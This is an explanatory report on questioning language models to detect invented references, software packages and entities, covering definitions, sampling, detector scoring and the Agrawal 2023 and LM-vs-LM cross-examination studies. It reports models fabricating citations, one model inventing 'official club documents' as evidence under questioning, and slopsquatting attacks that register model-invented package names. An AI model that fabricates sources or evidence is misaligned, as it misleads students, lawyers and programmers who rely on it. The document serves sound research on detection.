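# Questioning Language Models to Detect Invented References, Software Packages and Entities

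## What counts as a fabricated reference, package or entity, and how questioning can test for one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When people ask one for sources, software or facts, it sometimes names things that do not exist. This is usually called hallucination, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, points out that the word now covers almost every kind of error. "Fabricated" is a narrower term for a paper, court case, software package, person or other entity that a model names as real although no such thing exists. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, when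 there is no evidence that any such tiger existed.

Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot for papers on harbour silt and gets "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Silt Counts", by P. Tvedt and L. Okonmarsh, 2016 (made up for illustration, like the case and the package below). At best, she loses half an hour looking for it. If she adds it to her bibliography, reviewers can't check the evidence behind her claim, and co-authors who never used the chatbot share the blame. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) singles out these last two harms.

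A lawyer who cites the nonexistent case *Pellworth v. Dunmore Ferry Co.* in a brief misleads the judge about precedent and can be fined. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, ended in a $5,000 fine, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such filings.

A programmer who copies an install command for a nonexistent package, say one that turns bank statements into spreadsheets, usually just gets an error message. But installers fetch code by name from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and outsiders can register names that nobody has taken. Slopsquatting means registering a name that models tend to invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install the squatter's code. Unlike an invented paper, which won't later appear with the same title and authors,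 an invented package might later be created, so finding it in the registry doesn't show that it's safe to install.

### Existence, accuracy and support

Three questions about a citation are often confused: whether the item exists, whether the citation describes it correctly, and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a Florida court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers existence and accuracy but not support. Charlotin distinguishes all three. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

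A citation can point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical research questions, includes an audit of 4,649 model-written citations that would all pass an existence check, because their identifiers led to real records. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, and another 46.7% partially supported it. The remaining 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper, though another grading put that share at 10.6%. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades support on a six-step scale, from a cited paper on an unrelated topic to one that matches the claim in scope and strength.

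A reference's accuracy is harder to separate from its existence. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) scores the two separately and finds that the share of references with correct bibliographic details rose from 61% to 72% when the model ran at high reasoning effort. Separate scores matter because the software compares each reference with the closest record it can find. If a paper doesn't exist, a "major error" may only mean that the closest record was some other paper.

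Definitions differ on whether a real title with the wrong authors counts as fabricated. *CiteCheck* (2026) classes it as a "minor" hallucination because a real publication lies behind it. Shi and colleagues call it fake. They compare title, authors, identifier, venue and year with the retrieved record, allowing some slack on names and dates, and one mismatch is enough. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on the computing education literature, is the most conservative. It requires both that repeated manual searches fail to find the work and that the entry contains verifiably false details, so a missing author or venue doesn't count. These differences affect many citations. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a hand-sorting of 100 hallucinated citations in which 66 were wholly fabricated and 27 were partly corrupted versions of real ones. Two studies could therefore report quite different hallucination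 rates for the same bibliographies without either making a mistake.

The narrow definition of fabrication is the useful one for testing existence. It counts a citation as fabricated when no matching work exists, so a citation that gives the wrong year for a real paper is inaccurate but not fabricated. Some citations are still hard to classify, such as one that adds a few words to a real paper's title. Package names don't have this ambiguity, since an installer treats a name with one wrong letter as a different package. People are the hardest to check because no registry lists everyone.

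### Grounded is not the same as true

An item is grounded if it has a basis in the model's training data, but a grounded claim can still be false. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the false claim that people use 10% of their brains. A model that repeats it may be accurately reflecting its training data.

Whether something exists is also separate from whether it appears in a model's training data. A paper published last week exists, but it can't be in the training data of a model trained last year. A fictitious case that many news sites have reprinted could enter the training data of later models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a related way to sort errors by origin: the model recalled good data incorrectly, the data was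 corrupt, or there was no relevant data.

Outsiders rarely see training data, so experimenters approximate grounding by searching the web for the exact title. This is reasonable for papers, because publishers want people to find them. But the same search is often used to test both grounding and existence, while questioning can test only grounding. Concluding that something exists because the model has seen it requires a further inference.

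### How a model samples an answer

To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), the word "footballer" may get most of the probability after "Lionel Messi is a", because the training text mentions Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread thinly over many professions.

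Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three surnames have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable surname.

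Temperature affects any method that compares repeated answers. In the surname example, two separate draws match 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 65% of the time at temperature 0.5, although the model's knowledge is the same. At temperature 0 they essentially always match, so a match carries no information. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 samples at temperature 1, while Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 at temperature 0.5, so their agreement rates aren't directly comparable.

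The draw also depends on everything already in the conversation. If the model has just named Tvedt as the author and is asked again, the name is in its input, so it will most likely repeat it. An independent session is a new conversation whose input includes none of the model's earlier answers. A chat product that carries memories between conversations may not provide one. Agrawal and colleagues borrow the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately so that one account can't shape another.

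### Ways of checking

With the silt paper as the suspect, the methods look like this:

- A direct query is a yes-or-no question about existence: "Is there a paper called 'Seasonal Drift in Harbour Silt Counts'?"
- An indirect query is an open question about a detail that anyone who knew the item could give: "Who wrote 'Seasonal Drift in Harbour Silt Counts'?"
- Resampling means putting the same question several times in independent sessions, with random sampling on, and comparing the answers: ask who wrote the paper in ten new conversations and see whether the names match.
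- Cross-examination is a multi-turn exchange in which an examiner model questions the model that made the claim and then judges the claim: "Which harbours did the authors study?", then "How did they count the silt?", then a verdict.
- A lookup checks an outside record, such as a citation index, a case-law database or a package registry: search the index for the title.

Resampling works with either kind of query. Repeated direct queries give a share of yes answers. Repeated indirect queries give an agreement score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answers match, and a low score suggests fabrication. The argument for indirect queries is that a model can easily answer "yes" wrongly ten times, and those answers would match perfectly, whereas ten independent guesses at a list of authors probably wouldn't.

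### How to score a detector

A detector can wrongly pass a fabricated item or wrongly flag a real one. Most methods output a score, and an item passes if it scores at or above a threshold the user picks. Thresholds can be very lenient. In the consistency test of *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, a statement counts as supported if just 2 of 10 repeated answers are consistent with it.

Here is an invented example with 100 references, 60 real and 40 fabricated, and only three possible agreement scores.

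| Agreement score | Real | Fabricated | References passed if the threshold is here | Fabricated share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 8 | 63 | 19% |
| 0 | 9 | 28 | 100 | 40% |

The last column is the false discovery rate, the share of items the filter passes as real that are fabricated. With the threshold at 1, the filter passes 36 real references and 4 fabricated ones (4/40 = 10%), and wrongly flags 24 real ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it wrongly flags only 9 real references but passes 12 fabricated ones.

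The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector ranks a random real item above a random fabricated one, with a tie counting as half. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one real and one fabricated reference. Each of the 36 real references at score 1 ranks above 36 fabrications and ties with 4, for 38 points. Each of the 15 at score 0.5 ranks above 28 and ties with 8, for 32 points. Each of the 9 at score 0 ties with 28, for 14 points. The total is 1,368 + 480 + 126 = 1,974, so the AUC is 1,974/2,400, or about 0.82. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

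The false discovery rate depends heavily on what share of the items are fabricated, but AUC doesn't. With the threshold at 1, this detector passes 60% of real references and 10% of fabricated ones. On a list of 90 real and 10 fabricated references, it would pass 54 real and 1 fabricated, for a false discovery rate of about 2%. On a list of 10 real and 90 fabricated, it would pass 6 real and 9 fabricated, for a rate of 60%, though the AUC would still be 0.82.

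A detector is also hard to judge by one type of error alone. When Shi and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 467 fake citations from real manuscripts, it missed 129, or 28%. Whether that is good depends on how many real citations it flagged, since a tool that flagged every citation would miss no fakes.

### The stability assumption

All the questioning methods rest on the assumption that a model's answers about a real item agree because training left it with stable information about that item, while its answers about an invented item vary because it has no such information. Manakul and colleagues stated a version of this assumption for facts in general. Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, however. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compares several detection techniques across 16 models and finds that their scores track an answer's consistency across different prompts better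 than its correctness.

Checking whether a model answers consistently can fail in two ways. The model may repeat the same false answer, or it may answer correctly once and differently the next time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) described both failures for general questions in *SAC3* and concluded that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a true answer.

A real but obscure item can give varying answers, because its trace is too faint to fix them. Obscurity is common. In the 1.92 million papers that Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, assembled, 37% had two citations or fewer, and for papers in that range three models from 2024 and 2025 got the authors almost entirely wrong. (The prompt demanded names and offered no way to decline, and the study measured wrong answers rather than disagreement, so it bears on this failure only indirectly.)

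A model can also give consistent answers about an item it invented. If an invented title sounds like the work of one famous author, the model may name that author in every session. Training might also reinforce a falsehood. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models became somewhat more likely to pick out false statements that they had generated and that training had rewarded. Their test, however, used multiple-choice questions about general facts and stories rather than references. Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer that comes back every time a self-consistent error. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop a well-known detector based on resampling, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

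I expect an invented reference that the model describes the same way every time to do more harm than a false alarm about an obscure paper. The user can clear up the false alarm by looking up the paper, but the invented reference scores as high on agreement as the best-known papers in the field, so no threshold can separate them.

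## Asking a model about the papers it has just cited: the 2023 experiment

The comparison of direct and indirect queries goes back to a 2023 study by Agrawal and colleagues, published in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They asked six language models for computer science papers, then questioned each model about the titles it had produced. They assumed that a model with a real basis for citing a paper should also be able to name the paper's authors.

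The researchers chose references as a convenient case of a wider problem, much as geneticists chose fruit flies. A title doesn't change after publication, and anyone can search for it. An invented fact about a person's life is much harder to check because it can be phrased in many ways. The researchers say that consulting a publication index would detect fake references more accurately, but they hoped to learn something about the kinds of fabrication that no index covers.

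### The comparison with interviewing witnesses

The indirect query, like the independent session, comes from advice to detectives, who are told to ask open questions as well as to separate witnesses. In the paper's example, a detective does better with "Describe in detail what the suspect was holding" than with a yes-or-no question about a gun in the right hand. Two witnesses who saw nothing can easily both say yes to the gun, but they're much less likely to invent the same detailed description.

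The evidence that this kind of questioning works on people is mixed. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other less than honest pairs did, but only on questions they hadn't anticipated, such as those about spatial details. Accuracy at distinguishing lying pairs from honest ones ranged from 60% to 80%. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, found that such questions didn't raise interviewers' accuracy above chance.

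A language model should be easier to catch in one respect than a pair of human liars, who can agree on a story beforehand, because a model in an independent session has no earlier answer to repeat. But three sessions with one model aren't much like three witnesses, because they all rely on the same training and tend to produce the same guesses.

### Collecting and labelling the titles

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 specific topics in the Association for Computing Machinery's subject classification. They asked each model for the titles of five "existing references" on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The models were GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-35-turbo), GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

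Each model answered questions only about its own titles. This matches how a user would apply the method, but it makes models harder to compare, since a model can score well either because it recognizes papers reliably or because its invented titles are easy to spot.

To label the titles, the researchers searched for each one in quotation marks on Bing. They counted a title as grounded if the search returned any results and as fabricated otherwise. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One matched the Bing labels on all 100 titles, and the other three matched on 99 each. Their instructions let them accept a title if any errors in its wording were slips a person might make. A title missing the word "an" from its subtitle still counted as grounded, but one missing its whole subtitle counted as fabricated.

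That is a strong result for GPT-4's titles, though nobody ran the same check on the weaker models. The paper also prints 30 random titles per label for ChatGPT and GPT-4, each with the closest match from a manual search, and these show a little noise in the labels. For four of ChatGPT's 30 "grounded" titles, the manual search found only a differently worded match. "Quantum entanglement for secure communication", for example, matched what looks like a news headline about encryption. Conversely, Bing found nothing for GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", but the manual search found a work with exactly that title.

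### The questions and the scoring

The researchers wrote three versions of the direct query because a chat model's tendency to answer yes or no can depend on the phrasing. The first asked whether the reference exists. The second added that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference, and the third gave this context plus other references for comparison. They asked each version ten times at temperature 1 and scored it by the share of answers containing the word "yes". They then averaged the three scores to get a combined direct score.

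For the indirect query, the researchers asked the model who wrote the work and told it to list only names. They did this three times per title, in independent sessions. They then showed the same model each pair of lists and asked it to rate the overlap from 0 to 100, ignoring small differences such as middle initials. They had first tried software that matches strings of letters, but it was inaccurate. A reply that wasn't a list of authors got an overlap of 0. The agreement score is the average over the three pairs.

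Take the made-up harbour silt paper from the previous section, and suppose that three sessions give these authors:

- Session A: P. Tvedt, L. Okonmarsh
- Session B: P. Tvedt, R. Hallam
- Session C: J. Brandvik, M. Sorley

Lists A and B share one name out of two, so a sensible rating is 50. List C shares no names with A or B, so both of those pairs rate 0. The score is the average, (50 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 17 out of 100, which is 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1.

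If session B had named the same people as session A, the score would be (100% + 0% + 0%)/3, or about 0.33. The score would be this low even though two of the three sessions agreed completely, because the third list is used in two of the three comparisons. If all three lists were identical, the score would be 1 even if every name were wrong, because the method doesn't check the names against the real authors.

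### What the experiment found

All six models invented a large share of their titles. The table gives each model's fabrication rate and the single type of question that best separated its real titles from its invented ones.

| Model | Fabricated titles | Best single type of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Plain existence question, with the author question very close |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Author question |
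| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Author question |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Existence question that mentions a model produced the reference |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Author question |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Existence question that mentions a model produced the reference |

For GPT-4, the plain existence question reached an AUC of 0.887 and the author question 0.878, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as equally good. Asking for details therefore worked better than asking about existence for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, but not for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study. This is possibly because GPT-4 was less inclined than the others to say yes to whatever it was shown.

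Averaging the author score with the combined direct score gave the best AUC for every model, possibly because the two kinds of question tend to fail on different titles. For example, a model may wrongly answer that a plausible-sounding survey exists, then give three different author lists for it.

Questioning worked poorly on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and worst on Llama 2 7B. These three models also fabricated the most, so a self-check would have been least useful to the people who needed it.

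The 30-title samples show what the author scores look like up close. This table counts them:

| Sample of 30 titles | Score of 0 | In between | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, grounded | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4, fabricated | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, grounded | 2 | 9 | 19 |

Suppose a user of GPT-4 had kept only titles that scored at least 0.5. In these samples, 21 of the 30 grounded titles and 3 of the 30 fabricated ones would have passed. At the same rates, the user would have kept about 372 grounded titles and 47 fabricated ones out of GPT-4's full 1,000. The fabricated share would have fallen from 47% to about 11%, but the user would also have lost 30% of the grounded titles. These estimates are rough because a single title changes its group's pass rate by more than three percentage points.

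An 11% false discovery rate is a big improvement, but it is still far too high for a bibliography, because about three references in a list of 30 would be fake.

The experiment used about 6.6 million tokens and cost $412, not counting the Llama models, which ran on a machine with eight graphics processors. GPT-3 accounted for $258, GPT-4 for $74, ChatGPT for $5, and 3,000 Bing searches for the remaining $75. Asking GPT-4 all the questions cost about 7 cents per title, while the search that supplied the correct answer cost 2.5 cents. ChatGPT was cheaper than the search, at half a cent per title, but less accurate than GPT-4. The paper calls its methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", which seems fair for references, though token prices matter less where there is nothing to search.

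### Invented titles that passed and real ones that failed

GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, it named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of the three sessions.

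Both fabricated titles that scored 1 in the 30-title samples closely resemble real ones. ChatGPT produced *Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions*, and a work called *Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries* exists. GPT-4 reworded a real title about 4EM, a method for modelling businesses. The model is probably giving correct information about the wrong book in such cases, so asking ten times instead of three wouldn't help much.

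Many other inventions combined pieces of several titles. GPT-4's "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could be a mix of one real title about grid computing and another about cloud computing. It scored 0, plausibly because a mix of little-known titles doesn't suggest any one set of authors the way a famous title with a few extra words does.

Direct queries tended to fail on titles that merely sound likely, such as "A survey on X". Most topics have a survey, so "yes" is a good guess for a model that has never seen the title. Asking who wrote the paper has an advantage here, because a model can't infer the answer from the fact that most topics have a survey.

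The author question can fail on real but obscure works. ChatGPT correctly produced the titles *Handbook of Imaging Materials* and *Higher Order Equational Logic Programming*, but the author lists it gave for each did not overlap. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a model may have learned a title well enough to produce it without learning who wrote the work.

Some of the sampled documents are poorly suited to a question about authorship. People don't usually remember standards or specifications by their authors, and the samples include a web accessibility standard, which scored 0.61, and a network protocol specification, which scored 0.5. Several works might share the title *Random geometric graphs*, which scored 0.08, and if so, different answers could all be right.

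The 2023 paper describes passing a fabricated reference as worse than rejecting a real one, which is true for most purposes. But the rejections aren't random. The titles with a score of 1 include many well-known books, such as *JavaScript: The Good Parts* and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. A student who filtered a reading list this way would tend to keep the famous textbooks and lose the specialized work, which she was most likely to need help finding.

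### Does the model "know" that it is fabricating?

The paper's title asks whether models know when they're hallucinating references, and the authors answer with a qualified yes. They argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, it must already contain enough information to avoid many of them. The problem may then lie in how the model generates text rather than in its training, though they say only that hallucination is "not entirely a problem of training" and that it's less clear whether training needs to change. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* repeats the intuition that the model has the information but fails to use it when generating text.

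A high AUC is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of citations from ten commercial models, trained a classifier only on features of the citation text, with no information about which papers exist in the literature. The most useful feature was the number of authors, which is lower in fabricated citations. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.876, almost the same as GPT-4's on the author question, and 0.834 on citations from models left out of its training. GPT-4 and the classifier were tested on different data, and a bare title offers fewer clues than a full citation. Still, if invented references look different from real ones, a model could do fairly well on "Does this exist?" by reacting to a generic-sounding title, without recalling the paper.

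The results of the author question are harder to explain away like this. When GPT-4 names the same people for *File System Forensic Analysis* in three independent sessions, its training probably linked those names to that title. So the experiment gives good evidence that the model has stored information about many real works. For invented titles, it shows only that the model gives no consistent answer. That also happens with obscure real works, so I think it claims too much to say the model knows these titles are fake. A later section covers whether models also contain an internal signal for unfamiliar names.

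Results from a newer model give some support to the claim about generation. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* gave GPT-5.5 the title and abstract of a paper and asked for 20 relevant references, once at low and once at high reasoning effort. The prompt was the same both times, and the model couldn't search. At high effort, more of the references matched a real paper's title and authors, so the improvement came from a change in how the model produced its answer.

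However, this doesn't rule out training as a cause. One of the four authors, Adam Kalai, later argued with Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model trained to predict text well should hallucinate even if its training data contains no factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Kalai also co-wrote, develops the argument by comparing the task of producing a valid answer with that of judging whether a given answer is valid. Producing one is in a sense harder, because it implicitly requires judging every candidate answer.

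The paper's example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this first stage of training. The authorship of a little-known paper is similar, since hardly anything in a title determines who wrote it.

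On this view, it is unsurprising that a model recognizes its inventions better than it avoids them, and the gap doesn't show where the inventions came from. Training can produce these errors even if generating text differently would remove some of them. Later stages of training may add to the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes the argument that training and evaluation can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

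The prompt probably mattered too, because it required five titles even if the model could recall fewer. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation when the researchers hadn't asked for one, so every fabrication in that audit followed a request to cite.

I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one about generation versus training. GPT-4 could have avoided many of its fabricated references using information it already had, for instance by questioning itself and dropping the titles that failed. This would be true whether the fault lay in generation or in training.

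### Do the results hold for current models?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the author question on models from 2025 or 2026. The AUCs of 0.878 and 0.887 are 2023 results for GPT-4 on computer science titles, and quoting them as the method's accuracy today would be a mistake. Even for 2023, the authors warned that their comparison of direct and indirect queries might depend on the exact wording of the prompts.

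Models still fabricate references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, tested 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found fabrication rates from 14% to 95%. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that most responses contained a reference to a paper that no index lists.

There are newer results for something close to the direct query. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge citations without looking anything up. It flagged 120 of 467 fake citations, or 26%, and 54 of 2,889 real ones, or 2%. They also list earlier results that Shi and colleagues obtained by prompting other models directly about the same citations:

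| Model | Fake citations flagged | Real citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |

GPT-5.2 caught three times as many fakes as GPT-5.6 Luna, but it also called almost half of the real citations fake. Models differ in how readily they answer that something doesn't exist, and a user who asks one model once can't tell how readily that model does so.

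These results don't show that direct queries have stopped working, even though they look worse than GPT-4's in 2023. The citations came from real manuscripts, not from the model under test, so at least one author had already failed to catch them. Many also point to papers that exist; Tong and colleagues traced 252 of the 423 fakes they examined to a real work, and in 185 of those only the authors were wrong. A model that answers "yes, this paper exists" about such a citation is correct, but the benchmark counts the answer as a miss.

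Better models could make the author question more or less reliable. A model that remembers more authors should raise fewer false alarms about real papers. The 30-title samples provide slight evidence of this, as 8 grounded titles scored 0 for ChatGPT and only 2 for GPT-4. But a model with a better memory may also associate an invented title more strongly with a similar real book's authors. Three of GPT-4's fabricated titles scored 0.5 or more, against one of ChatGPT's, though with samples this small, that difference could easily be chance.

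Models also seem to recall a paper's authors less accurately than its other details. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) asked models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked the title, authors, venue, year and identifier separately. Authors were the least accurate field for every model. If this is still true of the newest models, the author question will keep flagging real papers whose titles the model has right.

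Agrawal and colleagues also suggested asking about the year or venue, but noted that a model could give several correct answers, because the same paper may appear as a preprint, at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal, all in different years. For things other than references, they proposed asking for "notable, distinguishing details" and comparing the answers. They tested neither idea. The next sections cover two different methods, multi-turn questioning by a second model and repeating the original request for citations.

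Anyone rerunning the experiment today would have to turn off web search and any memory between conversations. With search on, three matching author lists may only mean that the model found the same web page three times. Searching would be a better way to check the reference, but the experiment would no longer measure what the model can recall.

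## Cross-examination by a second model

Cross-examination involves asking many different questions and looking for answers that can't all be true, rather than repeating one question and comparing the answers, as with the author question. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to lead a witness into a contradiction. When two of a witness's statements conflict, at least one is false, although the conflict doesn't show which.

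The same model can act as both the examiner and the examinee (the model that made the claim) under different prompts, as in two of the study's three set-ups. The researchers considered this the cleaner test because both sides have the same knowledge. A stronger examiner might reject a false claim because it could already produce the right answer, in which case the questioning would have added nothing.

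### How an examination runs

In the setup stage, the examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. The researchers worded the setup prompt differently for each model. They invited GPT-3 to ask anything "in order to prove that the claim is wrong", while they told ChatGPT to gather background information and keep asking until it was sure. Each question then goes to the examinee with the instruction "Please answer the following questions regarding your claim".

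The examiner then reads the answers and replies yes or no when asked whether it has follow-up questions. If yes, it writes them and the examinee answers. This can go on for up to five turns, though most examinations had only one or two rounds of follow-ups and six or seven questions in all.

Finally, the examiner has to label the claim correct or incorrect. In 9% to 15% of examinations it did neither, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

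The paper's example is the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner's first questions were who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee answered the first question with Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. A follow-up question about Hymenaeus produced an answer that confirmed his role, and the examiner rejected the claim.

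The contradiction came from the simplest of the four questions, a rewording of the original. The other three helped the examiner explain how the mistake arose, since Hera really is associated with marriage.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and identified several tactics. The last column of this table applies them to the made-up harbour silt paper.

| Tactic | Example from the study | Question about the silt paper |
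|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the claim | In which year did the first *Fast and Furious* film come out? | In which year did the paper appear? |
| Testing an implication | Is Ben Affleck known for directing any films? | Has P. Tvedt written anything else about sediment? |
| Decomposition | What is the birth order of the Pevensie children, and who comes second? | Which journal printed it, and what does that journal cover? |
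| Asking for evidence | Does any documentation credit Bill Blake as the screenwriter of *Cover Up*? | Which databases list the paper? |

Both models rephrased the claim in about 60% of examinations. ChatGPT broke the claim into parts in about 75% of its examinations, and GPT-3 did so in 10%. The researchers suggest this difference might explain why ChatGPT was the better examiner, but the different setup prompts could also have contributed.

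Asking a model for evidence of its own claims is a doubtful tactic, because a model that can invent a paper can also invent a database entry for it. One true claim in the study was that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. Under questioning, the examinee answered that he had joined Sporting CP that year, the club he actually left. When the examiner asked for proof, the examinee cited official club documents as confirmation of the transfer.

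*Cross-Examiner* (2025), a later design for questioning a model about its explanations, gives some idea of how good automatic questions are. At least two human raters gave the top mark to 45% of the follow-up questions from its best version, and 30% were failures.

### An invented examination of an invented paper

In this invented example, the claim is that P. Tvedt and L. Okonmarsh published "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Silt Counts" in 2016. The examiner asks which harbours they studied, and the examinee names Bergen and Aberdeen. The examiner then asks how they counted the silt, and the examinee describes monthly samples from spring 2015 to spring 2017.

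The examiner then asks how a paper from 2016 could report samples from 2017. The examinee replies that the sampling ran from 2013 to 2015. The examiner rejects the claim because the examinee changed the dates when questioned about the contradiction.

If the examinee had given 2013 to 2015 from the start, nothing would have conflicted, and the examiner would probably have accepted the paper. A fluent model is more likely to give consistent dates like these than conflicting ones, because the publication year is in its input and it can generate dates that fit.

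### What the experiment found

The researchers used four sets of questions with known answers: LAMA and PopQA, which are built from database facts; TriviaQA, which contains trivia; and Natural Questions, which come from real users. They took 1,000 questions from each, had a model answer them in the form of claims, and removed ambiguous ones. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined itself, and ChatGPT also examined a small Llama model.

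They scored the examiner by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

On PopQA, ChatGPT reached an F1 of 85.4 out of 100 when it ran each examination three times and took the majority result. The best simpler method, in which the model was instructed in advance to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure, scored 65.2.

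Another baseline asked "Are you sure regarding the correctness of your claim?" and took the yes or no as the verdict. Most users would probably try something like this first, and it worked badly. It caught only 18% to 36% of ChatGPT's false claims, depending on the question set. (The paper prints an F1 of 63.9 for it on PopQA, but the precision and recall beside that number give about 49.)

F1 doesn't show how many false claims get through, but the paper's other figures do. This table works them out for 1,000 of ChatGPT's PopQA claims, of which 544 would be false:

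| Check | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 544 | 0 of 456 | 54% |
| "Are you sure?" | 194 of 544 | 54 of 456 | 47% |
| Three examinations, majority verdict | 457 of 544 | 68 of 456 | 18% |

Asking "Are you sure?" hardly changed the false discovery rate. Cross-examination cut it by two thirds, to 18%, which is still too high for anyone to rely on the accepted claims.

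The follow-up questions may matter less than they appear to in the paper. Removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 by about 6 to 10 points compared with a majority vote over three full examinations, but by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with a single full examination. Going from one examination to three raised F1 by 4.2 to 9.5 points. The three examinations differed because their follow-up questions were randomly sampled, so removing the follow-ups also removed most of the reason to vote. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from repetition, which takes about 20 questions per claim.

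All of these tests were about factual claims, not about whether a paper, package or person existed. This matters because questioning the examinee in the Hera example brought out a right answer it already had available, whereas there is no right answer about the silt paper to bring out.

The same problem affects the study's most impressive numbers. The researchers told the models to answer questions wrongly, which produced claims such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica." With majority voting, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its deliberate falsehoods. A model told to answer wrongly often knows the correct answer, whereas one that invents a paper usually has no correct information to give about it. Invented papers might therefore be harder to catch, or they might be easier because the model has to make up every detail. Cohen and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

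### Errors that support one another

In one examination, the examiner accepted ChatGPT's claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, although it has six. When questioned, ChatGPT correctly answered that the shape has eight faces and 12 edges, but said that three edges meet at each vertex, when four do. The two errors are consistent with the correct number of edges, because eight vertices with three edges each make 24 edge ends, or 12 edges.

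A better examiner could have caught the error by calculating the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, which is 2 for any solid of this kind but would be 8 − 12 + 8 = 4 here. The examiner, which was also ChatGPT, didn't do this calculation.

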